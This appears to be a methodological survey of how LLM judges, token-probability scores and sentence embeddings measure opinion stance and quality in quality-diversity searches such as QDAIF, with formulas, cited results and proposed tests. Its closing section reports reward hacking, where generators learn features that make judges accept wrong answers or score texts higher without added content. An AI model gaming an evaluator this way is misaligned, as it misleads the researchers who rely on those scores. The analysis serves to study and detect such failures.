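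These results are compatible with the halving in the essay study. Scoring each criterion in a separate call stops one score from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole text and can form an overall impression of it. The two studies also used different measures and tasks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that sending each criterion separately raises costs by much less than it raises the number of requests. Their main conclusions about accuracy were the same with separate and joint scoring, though they didn't measure halo.

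### A direct test with mirrored answers

To find out whether a judge separates quality from stance, researchers can write pairs of answers that differ only in the side they take:

- **For:** "Close Mill Street to cars. When the council tried it in May, shops had more customers."
- **Against:** "Keep Mill Street open to cars. When the council closed it in May, shops had fewer customers."

The street and the trial are fictional, so neither claim is known to be false. A judge may still find one claim more plausible, so several people, including supporters and opponents, should rate both answers for argument, accuracy and style. Experimenters should drop or rewrite any pair whose answers get unequal ratings.

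Each answer then needs a badly written version with the same content. The judge scores the quality of every version in one call and labels its stance in another, without seeing the other half of the pair. The results might look like these made-up figures:

| Version | Average quality score | Correct stance labels |
|---|---|---|
| For, well written | 0.82 | 98% |
| For, badly written | 0.55 | 90% |
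| Against, well written | 0.76 | 97% |
| Against, badly written | 0.49 | 78% |

This judge takes 0.06 off the quality score of opposing answers, whether they are well or badly written. Bad writing also lowers its accuracy by 8 percentage points on supporting answers and 19 on opposing ones. People should label the same texts, because bad writing can make a stance unclear, and only the judge's loss of accuracy beyond theirs counts as its own error. The errors may also fall mainly on one side. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three small models shifted towards neutral labels and labelled 28% to 44% of abortion tweets "against", compared with 67.5% in the human labels.

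The same design can test whether tone and source affect the labels. Researchers can make an answer calm or angry, or add or remove a phrase such as "As a Green voter", and count how many labels change. They should also repeat some calls with identical input and subtract the label changes that occur anyway.

If the quality difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 0.10, 100 independent pairs would measure the average difference to within about 0.02. The pairs should cover many arguments, with results reported for each one, because a judge that favours supporters who mention safety and opponents who mention freedom could have an average difference of zero and still pick the wrong elites.

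The judge shouldn't score texts it wrote unless researchers check for favouritism. *Clash of Languages* (2026) included this check when it had judges rate how even-handedly models argued for and against the same positions. Gemini rated its own pairs of arguments as even-handed 0.45 percentage points less often than two other judges did, so it showed no sign of favouring itself. The same audit found that a Cohere model had applied the rule for refusals backwards. Researchers would catch a mistake like that by reading a few dozen verdicts before the main test.

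## Stance scores computed from token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it chooses one. A judge that replies "positive" may have given that reply a probability of 0.99 or only 0.55. Some searches classify answers by these probabilities instead of the reply, which gives a continuous score rather than one of two labels.

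### From two probabilities to one score

QDAIF's sentiment judge worked this way. If P(positive) and P(negative) are the probabilities of its two permitted replies, the score is

s = P(positive) / (P(positive) + P(negative))

Suppose the judge gives "positive" a probability of 0.60, "negative" 0.15, and other tokens the remaining 0.25. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This calculation ignores the other tokens, so a judge that gave "positive" 0.04, "negative" 0.01, and "mixed" nearly all the rest would also produce a score of 0.80.

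An equivalent form uses the log-odds, L, which is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

L = ln P(positive) − ln P(negative)

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

A score of 0.80 corresponds to log-odds of about 1.4, and 0.995 to about 5.3. The scores printed beside example opinions in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* all match log-odds in steps of 0.25, probably because the software rounded the log-odds. The third decimal place therefore suggests more precision than the scores have.

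### Why QDAIF needed unequal bins

The judge was usually confident, so most opinions scored close to 0 or 1. When the QDAIF team divided the range into 20 equal bins, most texts landed in the end bins and the middle one stayed empty. The team then kept one border at 0.50 and moved the others towards the ends. Above 0.50, the next borders are at 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. From there they are 0.01 apart up to 0.98 and 0.005 apart up to 0.995, and the lower half mirrors the upper one. Narrow bins make sense at the ends because small differences in score there reflect large differences in log-odds. Going from 0.98 to 0.995 raises the log-odds by about 1.4, the same as going from 0.5 to 0.8.

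One of the methods the team compared with QDAIF needed distances between texts, so they converted the scores to a scale on which all bins are equally wide. A score s in bin k (counting from 0), with borders a and b, becomes

u = (k + (s − a) / (b − a)) / 20

A score of 0.9975 is halfway through bin 19, so it becomes 19.5 / 20 = 0.975. A score of 0.35 is halfway through bin 9, which runs from 0.20 to 0.50, so it becomes 0.475.

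The unequal bins spread the opinions more evenly and gave a significantly higher QD score. But for stories on a scale from horror to romance, equal bins did significantly better, because the unequal ones put most stories in the middle. So designers have to fit the bin borders to each judge and question. An even spread doesn't prove that the borders mean anything, since someone could choose borders that spread random scores evenly too.

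The texts themselves are the better evidence for unequal bins. With equal bins, the elite at the positive end called vegetables a great source of vitamins but "a little boring", while with unequal bins, it preferred plant-based food to meat because of the taste. Equal bins put every score above 0.95 in one bin, so a lukewarm text can displace an enthusiastic one. Unequal bins divide that range into seven.

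### Confidence and strength

Moving the borders never changes the order of the scores, and that order is itself doubtful. These opinions come from the methods that the team compared with QDAIF, all scored by the same judge:

| Opinion | Score |
|---|---|
| Eating plant-based foods "is a good thing" | 0.997 |
| "Kids can eat vegetables if we make them fun." | 0.993 |
| "The best vegetable is the one that tastes best to the individual." | 0.989 |
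| The writer enjoys vegetables for their taste and nutrients | 0.989 |
| The writer eats a lot of plant-based food but is "not 100% strict" | 0.881 |
| The writer feels ashamed of not eating vegetables but has no firm opinion | 0.029 |
| The writer dislikes vegetables and eats meat and ice cream instead | 0.011 |

The remark about the best vegetable is neutral, but it has the same score as the response from a writer who enjoys vegetables and a higher score than the one from someone who eats a lot of them. The response with no firm opinion scores almost as low as the one expressing dislike of vegetables.

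This is probably because the score measures the judge's confidence in the label. "On balance, I'd support a few more car-free streets" is a mild opinion but clearly positive. An ideal judge would label it positive with full confidence and give it a score of 1, the same as "Close every street in the city to cars."

A more accurate judge could therefore make the problem worse. A judge is calibrated if, for example, the labels it gives with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. If a calibrated judge can tell which side every text is on, all its scores are close to 0 or 1 and contain almost no information about the strength of the stance. The middle bins then collect texts whose side is hard to identify. In the test of unequal bins, the writer of one middle elite claimed both to like vegetables and not to like them.

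Accuracy on two-way labels can't reveal this weakness. The team's training had raised their judge's accuracy on a standard sentiment test from 60% to 96%, but that test only involves labeling sentences as positive or negative.

### Asking for a point on a scale

Researchers can instead ask the judge how strong the stance is, for example on a scale from 1 to 9. If P(k) is the probability of the reply k, the probability-weighted mean is

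s = Σ k × P(k) / Σ P(k), summed over k = 1 to 9

If the judge gives 5 a probability of 0.1, 6 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.5 + 3.6 + 2.1 = 6.2. High confidence is less of a problem with this scale, because a judge can put all its probability on an intermediate score such as 6. The scale stops at 9 because some models split 10 into two tokens.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, tested this method on three sets of American political texts:

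- **Fear of immigration:** 334 answers to a survey question.
- **Negativity:** 935 campaign advertisements from the 2008 Senate elections.
- **Grandstanding:** 3,499 statements by members of Congress in committee hearings.

Crowd workers had compared texts in pairs, for instance by choosing the more negative of two advertisements. The researchers turned more than 54,000 of these comparisons into reference scores, then tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. None of the three sets of comparisons measures support for a policy, but all three measure degree, such as how negative an advertisement is, which most stance benchmarks don't.

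Scores based only on each model's most probable number clustered on a few values, a pattern called heaping. Llama 3.3 70B gave most advertisements a 1 or an 8. Scores from different models clustered on different numbers, and agreement between models was moderate at best, even within the same family. One likely cause is that some numbers are much more common than others in training text. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

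The probability-weighted mean can smooth out these clusters, but only if the judge spreads its probability over several numbers. Larger models tended to put nearly all their probability on one number, so weighting changed their scores little. Even after weighting, Llama 3.3 70B's scores for the advertisements were bunched at about 0.0, 0.9 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an archive divided that scale into five equal cells, these scores would fill only the two end cells, however varied the advertisements were.

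A rank correlation does not show this problem. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's and Qwen 2.5 72B's scores for the advertisements had similar rank correlations with the reference scores (0.89 and 0.91), but Llama's typical error was 0.29 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than twice Qwen's 0.13. Licht and colleagues advise researchers to report both the correlation and the error.

### Comparing answers in pairs

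A judge can also compare two answers and pick the one that supports the proposal more strongly. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into one score per answer. If answers i and j have scores zᵢ and zⱼ, the probability that the judge picks i is

P(i over j) = e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ)

An answer that scores 1.1 higher than another should win 75% of the comparisons between them. Software finds the scores that best fit all the recorded choices.

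The method can't determine where neutral lies unless people mark some answers as neutral, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The distances between scores depend on how reliably the judge picks the stronger answer. A judge that always noticed even the smallest difference would rank the answers correctly, but the distances would mean little.

The number of calls is a bigger obstacle. Comparing every pair of the 2,000 texts in one QDAIF run would take almost two million calls. Researchers usually compare each text with only some of the others, but *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) estimates that this still takes about 20 times as many calls as rating each text once, which would be 40,000 calls instead of 2,000. A search also needs a score as soon as an answer arrives, so it would have to compare each new answer with a fixed set of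 earlier ones.

Licht and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model, on the human comparisons. It then scores each text individually in a single call. The table gives the rank correlation with the reference scores and, in brackets, the typical error. The Qwen prompts included five examples.

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, pairwise | 0.84 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.19) |
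| Qwen 2.5 72B, weighted mean | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.92 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.29) |
| DeBERTa, 1,000 training pairs | 0.83 (0.23) | 0.88 (0.20) | 0.70 (0.21) |
| DeBERTa, all training pairs | 0.91 (0.18) | 0.91 (0.19) | 0.78 (0.16) |

Pairwise comparison generally beat asking for a single score, and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, generally beat both. The weighted average's advantage over pairwise comparison is clearer for ranking than for closeness to the reference scores, since Qwen's pairwise scores had smaller errors than its weighted averages on two of the three sets. That may be partly because the reference scores, like the pairwise scores, came from a Bradley–Terry model.

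Human experts had also rated texts from two of the sets directly. Their ratings had a rank correlation with the crowd's scores of 0.77 for fear and 0.85 for negativity, while Qwen's weighted means had correlations of 0.85 and 0.91 with the same scores. The model ordered these texts about as well as the experts did. The crowd's scores also contain errors. For the survey answers, the researchers picked pairs that Qwen and the crowd had ordered very differently, and four new annotators usually preferred Qwen's order.

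For an archive, the weighted mean with a few examples is the best starting point, because it needs one call per answer and no training data. DeBERTa needed at least 1,000 human comparisons, and collecting them is worth the effort only if a search will run for a long time on one question. Training it on scores instead of comparisons took even more data.

### Reasoning and restricted access

Many current judges write out their reasoning before they give a score, which makes the final probabilities much less useful. Once a judge has written that a text "mildly supports the plan, so 6", the next number is almost certain to be 6. The judge might write different reasoning and reach a different score on another run, so measuring its uncertainty takes several runs. Licht and colleagues left reasoning out of their tests because earlier research had found that it can concentrate nearly all the probability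 on one score.

Providers also restrict access to token probabilities. Denney and DiGiuseppe report that OpenAI returns at most the five most probable tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and none when the model reasons. Anthropic returns no probabilities. On a nine-point scale, five tokens leave at least four numbers without a probability. This has little effect on the mean score when the reported numbers hold nearly all the probability. If they hold 99%, the missing numbers can change the mean by at most 0.08 points.

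Overconfidence is a more serious problem. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked models which of two European parties was further to the right. GPT-6 Luna gave probabilities below 0.01 or above 0.99 in 74% of cases, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Anyone who runs an open model can read all its probabilities, so open models are currently the more practical choice for a continuous score.

### Decision models

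In September 2026, TypeSafe released JEV, the first of several "decision models". The user supplies a text, a question and a fixed list of answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. JEV can also return a probability-weighted mean over two to ten levels that the user describes in words. JEV solves the problem of missing probabilities, but it rounds them to two decimals, which is too coarse for QDAIF's narrowest bins.

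Denney and DiGiuseppe tested JEV on 945 tweets about two Supreme Court decisions. They subtracted the probability of "negative" from the probability of "positive" and compared the result with the average rating of three experts. The correlation was 0.740, lower than the 0.789 for GPT-4 in an earlier study. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B also did better than JEV.

Decision models have a problem similar to heaping. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 36 datasets with ordered labels. It measured the spread of each model's decisions with the effective number of labels, e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ and pₖ is the share of decisions that went to label k. A judge that uses five stance labels equally often has an effective number of 5, which falls to about 3.4 if the shares are 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5%.

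On average, the models' effective number was 60% to 76% of the human number. On four datasets with unordered labels, such as topics, it was 87% to 102%. Finer scales widened the gap. When Gao and colleagues divided the same 1,400 texts from each of three datasets into 14 levels instead of two, JEV's shortfall grew from 4% to 46%. Larger models were more accurate but did not reliably use more of the scale.

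Most models' average probabilities still covered the scale broadly, so the narrowing happened mainly when the model picked its most probable label. A mean weighted by the probabilities should lose less information. Rao and Callison-Burch found some support for this when they had JEV rate essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. JEV's weighted mean, rounded to the nearest level, matched human ratings significantly more often than its most probable label on four of seven datasets and was never significantly worse. For Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, the weighted mean was better on two datasets and worse on two.

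Using probabilities as scores also exposes an archive to influences that do not change the label. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had eight decision models choose the better of two responses, then added cues such as an emotional tone or an invented citation. For four kinds of cue, the typical model kept its choice but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts. Repeating a prompt unchanged moved the probability by only 0.003. The study did not test stance scores, but in QDAIF a drop of 0.015, from 0.996 to 0.981, is enough to move a text by three bins.

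### Testing whether a score tracks strength

A judge's scores can also correlate highly with human ratings even if the judge can't measure strength. Suppose people's ratings are spread evenly from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and a judge always identifies the correct side but gives every supporter +1 and every opponent −1. The correlation with people's ratings is then 0.5 / 0.577, or about 0.87, as high as the best results in the checks on model-written answers.

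Researchers therefore need to test each side separately. They could take 100 answers that everyone labels "for" and have people choose the stronger answer in each of 1,000 pairs. They could then compute the rank correlation between the scores from these comparisons and the judge's scores. The judge that detects only the side would give all 100 answers the same score and fail the test. Each answer would appear in 20 comparisons, about as many as in two of the three sets that Licht and colleagues used.

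A second test would separate strength from clarity, because strong opinions are often also the clearest. For example:

| Answer | Strength | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Close every street in the city to cars." | strong | clear |
| "On balance, I'd support a few more car-free streets." | mild | clear |
| "Oh sure, what this city needs is more traffic." | strong | sarcastic |

If the score tracks strength, the sarcastic answer should score above the mild one. If it tracks confidence, the mild answer should score about as high as the first, and the sarcastic one should score closer to the middle. The test needs many such sets, and people should rate the strength of every answer, since they may read the sarcasm differently from its writer.

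The designer needs to check the borders between cells separately, and can do so by having people rate a sample of answers from every cell without seeing the scores. The average rating should rise from each cell to the next. If two neighbouring cells have the same average in a reasonably large sample, the designer should merge them, because the border between them adds to coverage without separating distinguishable positions.

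## Sentence embeddings and learned categories compared with judges

A search can also sort answers by their sentence embeddings instead of asking a judge to label them. A sentence embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings are supposed to get similar lists. The same model gives the same text practically the same numbers every time, but two texts with similar embeddings can take different positions.

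### Why opposite opinions can lie close together

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom divides by their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. Take made-up embeddings with only three numbers, for "about the ban", "about the tax" and "in favour":

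| Sentence | Embedding | Similarity to the first |
|---|---|---|
| "I support the ban" | (3, 0, 1) | 1.0 |
| "I oppose the ban" | (3, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
| "I support the tax" | (0, 3, 1) | 0.1 |

The two sentences about the ban are close because subject affects the distance between them more than stance does. The numbers in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings, but the problem is the same. All the answers in an archive address one question, which removes some of the difference in subject. Their arguments still vary, so answers for and against car-free streets could be close together if both discuss the school run.

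*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave embedding models queries such as "Find statements rejecting" followed by a claim, and ranked a collection of arguments by their similarity to the query. The difficult cases, called hard negatives, were arguments about the same claim with the opposite stance. If a claim had four correct arguments, they checked the top four results. The table covers 71 claims held out from training.

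| Model | Correct | Opposite stance | Other claims | Correct after training | Opposite stance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 41.9% | 38.1% | 19.9% | 82.2% | 8.8% |
| Instructor-XL | 53.1% | 45.9% | 1.0% | 83.9% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 59.7% | 39.7% | 0.7% | 95.0% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen almost always found arguments about the right claim, but only 60% of those had the right stance. Guessing would have given about 50%, since the collection had nearly equal numbers of supporting and attacking arguments. On queries for attacking arguments, Instructor-XL returned slightly more supporting than attacking ones.

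A reranker, a model that reads the query and the argument together, only slightly reduced Qwen's stance errors, from 39.7% to 38.5%. It raised the error rate from 2.0% to 35.3% when applied to the trained Qwen model's results.

### Training an embedding on stance

Sparacino and colleagues trained the models on sets of three texts: a query, a correct argument and a hard negative. Training pulled the correct argument towards the query and pushed the hard negative away. *Tribrid* (2021) describes an earlier use of this idea in STANCY, a 2019 network based on the assumption that a claim and a text supporting it should have similar representations. *TATA* (2023) trained one layer of its model to group texts by stance (for, neutral or against) regardless of topic, which would move "I support the ban" towards "I support the tax".

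Training a model on stance can make it worse at recognising an argument's subject. On arguments written by GPT-5, the share of Qwen's results that had the right stance but concerned another claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse. They reduced it by adding arguments about other claims to the training data, along with arguments that Gemini 3.5 Flash had rewritten to reverse their stance. Qwen improved, but this increased stance errors in the two smaller models.

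Topical collapse matters less in an archive built around one question, because a separate quality check can reject off-topic answers. It would matter if the embedding also had to distinguish between arguments. The need for labelled examples is a larger obstacle, since the team started with about 2,200 labelled arguments on 283 claims and a search on a new question may have none. A model trained on other claims could still be useful, because the team tested its model on claims it had not seen in training.

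### The comparison in QDAIF

The retrieval test ranks many texts against one query. A descriptor can instead compare one text with two opposite queries, which should cancel some of the similarity due to subject matter. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* tried this in 2023, using a 13-billion-parameter embedding model to measure each opinion's distance from "This is a positive opinion" and from an opposite sentence. The software combined the two distances into a score between 0 and 1, which determined the opinion's bin.

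The team ran this version under four setups and compared each with a matching run guided by the judge. The setups differed in whether the search started from hand-written opinions and in how many of the prompt's examples it changed at each step. Two people rated five texts from each run.

| Starting texts | Examples changed | Quality, embedding | Quality, judge | Label agreement, embedding | Label agreement, judge |
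|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| generated | all | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| hand-written | all | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| generated | one | 2.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| hand-written | one | 2.3 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

People gave the judge-guided texts higher quality ratings in all four pairs, by an average of 1.4 points out of 5. With four pairs, this would happen by chance one time in 16, so the size of the gap is better evidence than its consistency. But the embedding also supplied the quality score, by measuring how close each text was to a sentence describing the topic, which rewarded texts that echoed that sentence. The lower ratings could therefore come entirely from how the search measured quality, and are not evidence against embeddings as descriptors.

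The label agreement is more relevant but too uncertain to settle the question. Each figure rests on ten human labels, so one label changes it by 0.1. In total, the embedding matched 27 of 40 labels and the judge matched 31. That is a difference of 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points even if all the labels were independent.

The texts also differed, because each method guided its own searches. The two raters agreed with each other on 13 of the 20 texts from the embedding runs (65%) and 17 of the 20 from the judge runs (85%). The embedding matched a rater 68% of the time, about as often as the raters matched each other, while the judge matched a rater 78% of the time, slightly less often than the raters matched each other. A fair comparison would have both methods label the same texts. A fair comparison of complete searches would keep the quality judge the same and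 change only the descriptor.

### Letting the data choose the axes

The two query sentences still name an axis in advance. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (Cully, 2019) introduced AURORA, a method that needs no named axis. In one test, a simulated device threw a projectile, and the software recorded its path as 100 numbers. AURORA reduced these to two with either principal component analysis (PCA) or an autoencoder. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the data into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the original.

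The method works in a loop:

1. Generate random solutions and learn a two-number descriptor from their data.
2. Run the search with that descriptor.
3. Learn the descriptor again from the solutions now in the archive.
4. Refile every solution, keeping only the best of any that now lie too close together, and return to step 2.

Cully compared the resulting collections with one based on the height and distance of each path's highest point, using a divergence that is zero when two collections are spread in the same way. The divergence was about 0.05 for PCA and 0.10 for the autoencoder, compared with 0.69 when the search used the throw's settings as its descriptor.

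That success may not carry over to opinions. Projectile paths differ mainly in height and distance, which a designer would also choose to measure. Answers about car-free streets may differ most in length, tone or the people they mention, and PCA would then capture those differences rather than stance. Relearning the descriptor also changes the meaning of each cell, so coverage before and after an update is no more comparable than coverage under two different judges.

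People can steer the axes by comparing examples. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, used judgments of whether solution 2 or solution 3 is more similar to solution 1. If the answer is solution 2, training minimises

loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

Here z is a solution's position in the learned space, D is distance and m is a chosen margin. With m = 0.5 and distances of 0.4 and 0.6, the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero when solution 3 is at least 0.5 farther away than solution 2. The method collects new judgments as the search finds new solutions. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed a similar approach and also reported that it matched human requirements more closely than learning from data alone.

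Ding and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm and a robot in a maze, where the correct descriptor was position. The table shows the share of position cells filled by all the solutions the search found, and the share filled by those left in its final archive. For AURORA, each column shows the best result from four variants.

| Descriptor | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
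|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA | 63.2% | 20.3% | 46.7% | 23.7% |
| Learned from similarity | 77.3% | 59.9% | 51.3% | 27.2% |
| True position | 79.5% | 79.5% | 52.7% | 52.6% |

In the maze, the search using learned similarity found almost as many positions as the search using the true descriptor, but it kept only about half of the ones it found. An opinion search with a learned descriptor could discard distinct positions in the same way, which is another reason to keep a full log.

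The "human" judgments in these two tests were simulated from the true positions, so they contained no human error and gave the method information that AURORA lacked. For a third test, on generated images, a model trained on people's similarity judgments provided the feedback. In a blind study, 50 people judged the new method's images more diverse in 67% of responses and favoured ordinary sampling in 25%. This is good evidence for images, but Ding and colleagues did not test text.

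Asking which opinions are more similar is ambiguous. A person who compares subjects will match "Yes. Children could walk to school" with "No. Children need to be driven to school", while a person who compares stances will match it with "Yes. Shops would get more customers". Researchers would have to ask which answer takes a more similar position, so they would again be specifying what to compare.

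### Measuring coverage without named positions

Embeddings can also measure coverage after a search has finished. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) embedded each sentence of book reviews and clustered the sentences into "aspects", such as comments on how long the author takes to write a book. They then counted the aspects in each review and used the counts to cluster the reviews into five "perspectives" per book. Human reviews defined the clusters, and the team checked which clusters the model-written reviews covered.

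| Source, with the model playing different personas | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 50.4% |

Held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. The ranking of these three models reverses between the columns, so which one looks most varied depends on the choice of level. Majer and colleagues conclude that models mention many aspects but combine them in few ways. Part of the gap could also come from length, because the perspectives are based on counts and longer reviews have more sentences to count.

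To check the aspects, the team showed GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one from another. It picked out the odd sentence 72% to 95% of the time, depending on how the team chose the sentences, compared with 20% for guessing. A cluster can pass this test and still mix stances. In one error, a sentence from a reviewer who couldn't see why a book was on so many recommended lists was grouped with sentences urging people to read it. The team did not report how often this happened.

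Yang and colleagues avoid clusters by counting a human response as covered if at least one model output lies within a set distance of it. They use the typical distance between a human response and its 15th-nearest human neighbour. Measured coverage depends heavily on this choice. When models listed uses for a rope, their coverage was 21% of the human benchmark with a shorter distance and 60% with a longer one.

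Two people and two language models then checked 600 of the closest pairs. For the rope task, they judged 77% of the covered pairs and 23% of the uncovered ones clearly similar. For Harry Potter fan fiction, only 52% of the covered pairs clearly shared a theme and 32% an event. Embedding distance is therefore a reasonable guide to similarity for short, simple ideas but a weak one for longer texts. Its reliability for an opinion of several paragraphs is probably somewhere in between, and none of these checks measured whether the two texts took the same side. OvertonBench doesn't have this problem because it relies on people's votes and ratings.

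### Combining embeddings with a judge

Embeddings suit questions whose answers can't all be listed in advance, but someone still has to interpret the clusters. Majer and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge for this step, giving each cluster a topic and a sentiment. A judge classifies responses along a named axis from the start, but its labels depend on how the prompt words that axis. Embedding scores based on two query sentences have the same weakness, since a different pair would give different scores. Embeddings give more repeatable results than most judges, but their errors also recur from run to run.

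It would be sensible to have a judge assign the stance and use an embedding to separate the arguments within each stance. Four groups of arguments and three stances would give 12 cells, and supporters who discuss schools would no longer compete with those who discuss shops. Fixing the groups before the search starts would keep the meaning of each cell constant. With more cells, a mislabelled answer has more chances to fill an empty one, so the designer would still need to check the judge's stance labels for errors. The same combination could improve Yang and colleagues' measure if a human answer counted as covered only when the nearby text had the same stance.

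Sparacino and colleagues tested a different hybrid that added a small weight for shared keywords to the trained embedding. On arguments about brain-tumour treatments, this raised Qwen's share of correct results from 69.0% to 72.3%. But keywords carry no information about stance, and larger weights generally increased stance errors. Keywords would help an archive recognise unusual subjects but not positions.

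Mirrored answers, like the pair for and against closing Mill Street, are a simple test of any embedding. Researchers could embed 100 such pairs on varied arguments and find each answer's nearest neighbour. If the nearest neighbour is usually the opposing answer from the same pair, the embedding mostly reflects subject and wording. For a descriptor based on two query sentences, they could count how often the supporting answer in a pair gets the more supportive score. A descriptor that did not capture stance would get about 50 of the 100 pairs right.

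## What happens when texts are selected by the judge's scores

A judge's accuracy on a fixed sample applies to similar texts, but a search changes the texts. It selects answers by the judge's labels and scores and uses them as examples for the next ones, so later answers may contain more of whatever the judge gets wrong.

Suppose a stance judge labels 1% of ordinary moderate answers about car-free streets as "strongly for", but makes that mistake on half of the moderate answers that contain a certain emphatic phrase. If 2% of the answers in the test sample contain the phrase, the error rate is

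0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 2%

In the search, answers with the phrase fill the "strongly for" cell and become parents. If 40% of new answers later contain the phrase, the error rate becomes

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 50% ≈ 21%

The judge is the same, and repeating the original test would still give 2%.

### Kept errors and learned errors

An archive can collect errors even if the generator, the model that writes the answers, never changes. As with lucky elites, selection picks out the few answers the judge got wrong, while the error rate on new answers stays at 2%. That rate rises to 21% only if the generator produces more of the features the judge overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score through features the score was not meant to reward.

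Selection alone can work well. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), fixed models wrote 4 to 40 answers to each medical or scientific question, and a judge picked the best one. A separate grader scored the chosen answers higher than a single answer, by an average of 7.8 points out of 100 with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40. The average gain can be large even if the judge makes occasional mistakes, but a single mistake is enough to fill an empty cell.

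When the generator learns from the judge, the judge's error rate can rise sharply. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, using as the only reward the opinion of a judge that did not see the correct answers. The table shows the results for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Generator's accuracy at the start | Accuracy at step 150 |
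|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |

When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the same generator's accuracy stayed at about 32%, so the judges probably caused the large drops. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start were generally fooled less. But the Llama and OLMo judges started almost level and ended 13 points apart, so a test before training only roughly predicts the outcome. These judges are small and old, and maths has correct answers, so the percentages don't apply to stance.

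MAP-Elites doesn't retrain the generator, but a prompt can also carry learned features. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrote a prompt to improve a judge's scores. Eventually, every explanation produced with the prompt included words the judge favoured, which raised the score without adding content. QDAIF's prompts use texts the judge has already selected as examples, and these could pass on such features in the same way.

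A generator can't learn to exploit a flaw it hardly ever encounters. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a generator learned to exploit a deliberately flawed judge after the judge had accepted about 300 answers that triggered the flaw. In another run, the generator produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and did not go on to exploit the flaw. In an archive, however, even a single misfiled elite is as likely as any other elite to become a parent.

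### What the QDAIF team observed

The best-documented case in a quality-diversity search is *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023). In its human audit, people's ratings generally rose with the judge's quality score, but not between 0.995 and 1. The team suspected reward hacking. Another, simpler explanation for the opinion texts is that their quality score measured the judge's confidence that a text was on topic, and greater confidence about the topic doesn't make a text better.

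In either case, MAP-Elites pushes elites towards this range. The opinions that the team printed from late in two runs scored about 0.99, and several repeat one sentence three times with small changes. A search for quality alone also narrowed what the generator wrote. The last three texts printed from that search all begin by saying the writer doesn't like vegetables. They scored at least 0.96, compared with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.82 for three early texts. All three are on topic, so the judge was not wrong about them.

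The starting texts greatly affected people's ratings. Some runs started from three hand-written examples, called seeds, and others from texts that the model wrote without examples. Each row of the table averages 15 texts from one opinion run and two story runs.

| Starting texts | Examples changed at each step | Human QD score | Quality rating | Judge and rater agree | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
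| generated | all | 0.383 | 2.2 | 60% | 60% |
| hand-written | all | 0.772 | 3.9 | 83% | 80% |
| generated | one | 0.540 | 2.8 | 70% | 80% |
| hand-written | one | 0.763 | 3.8 | 80% | 80% |

When all the examples were changed at each step, the human QD score was twice as high with seeds as without them. By the judge's scores, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance, so a researcher who relied on the judge would have missed most of the difference.

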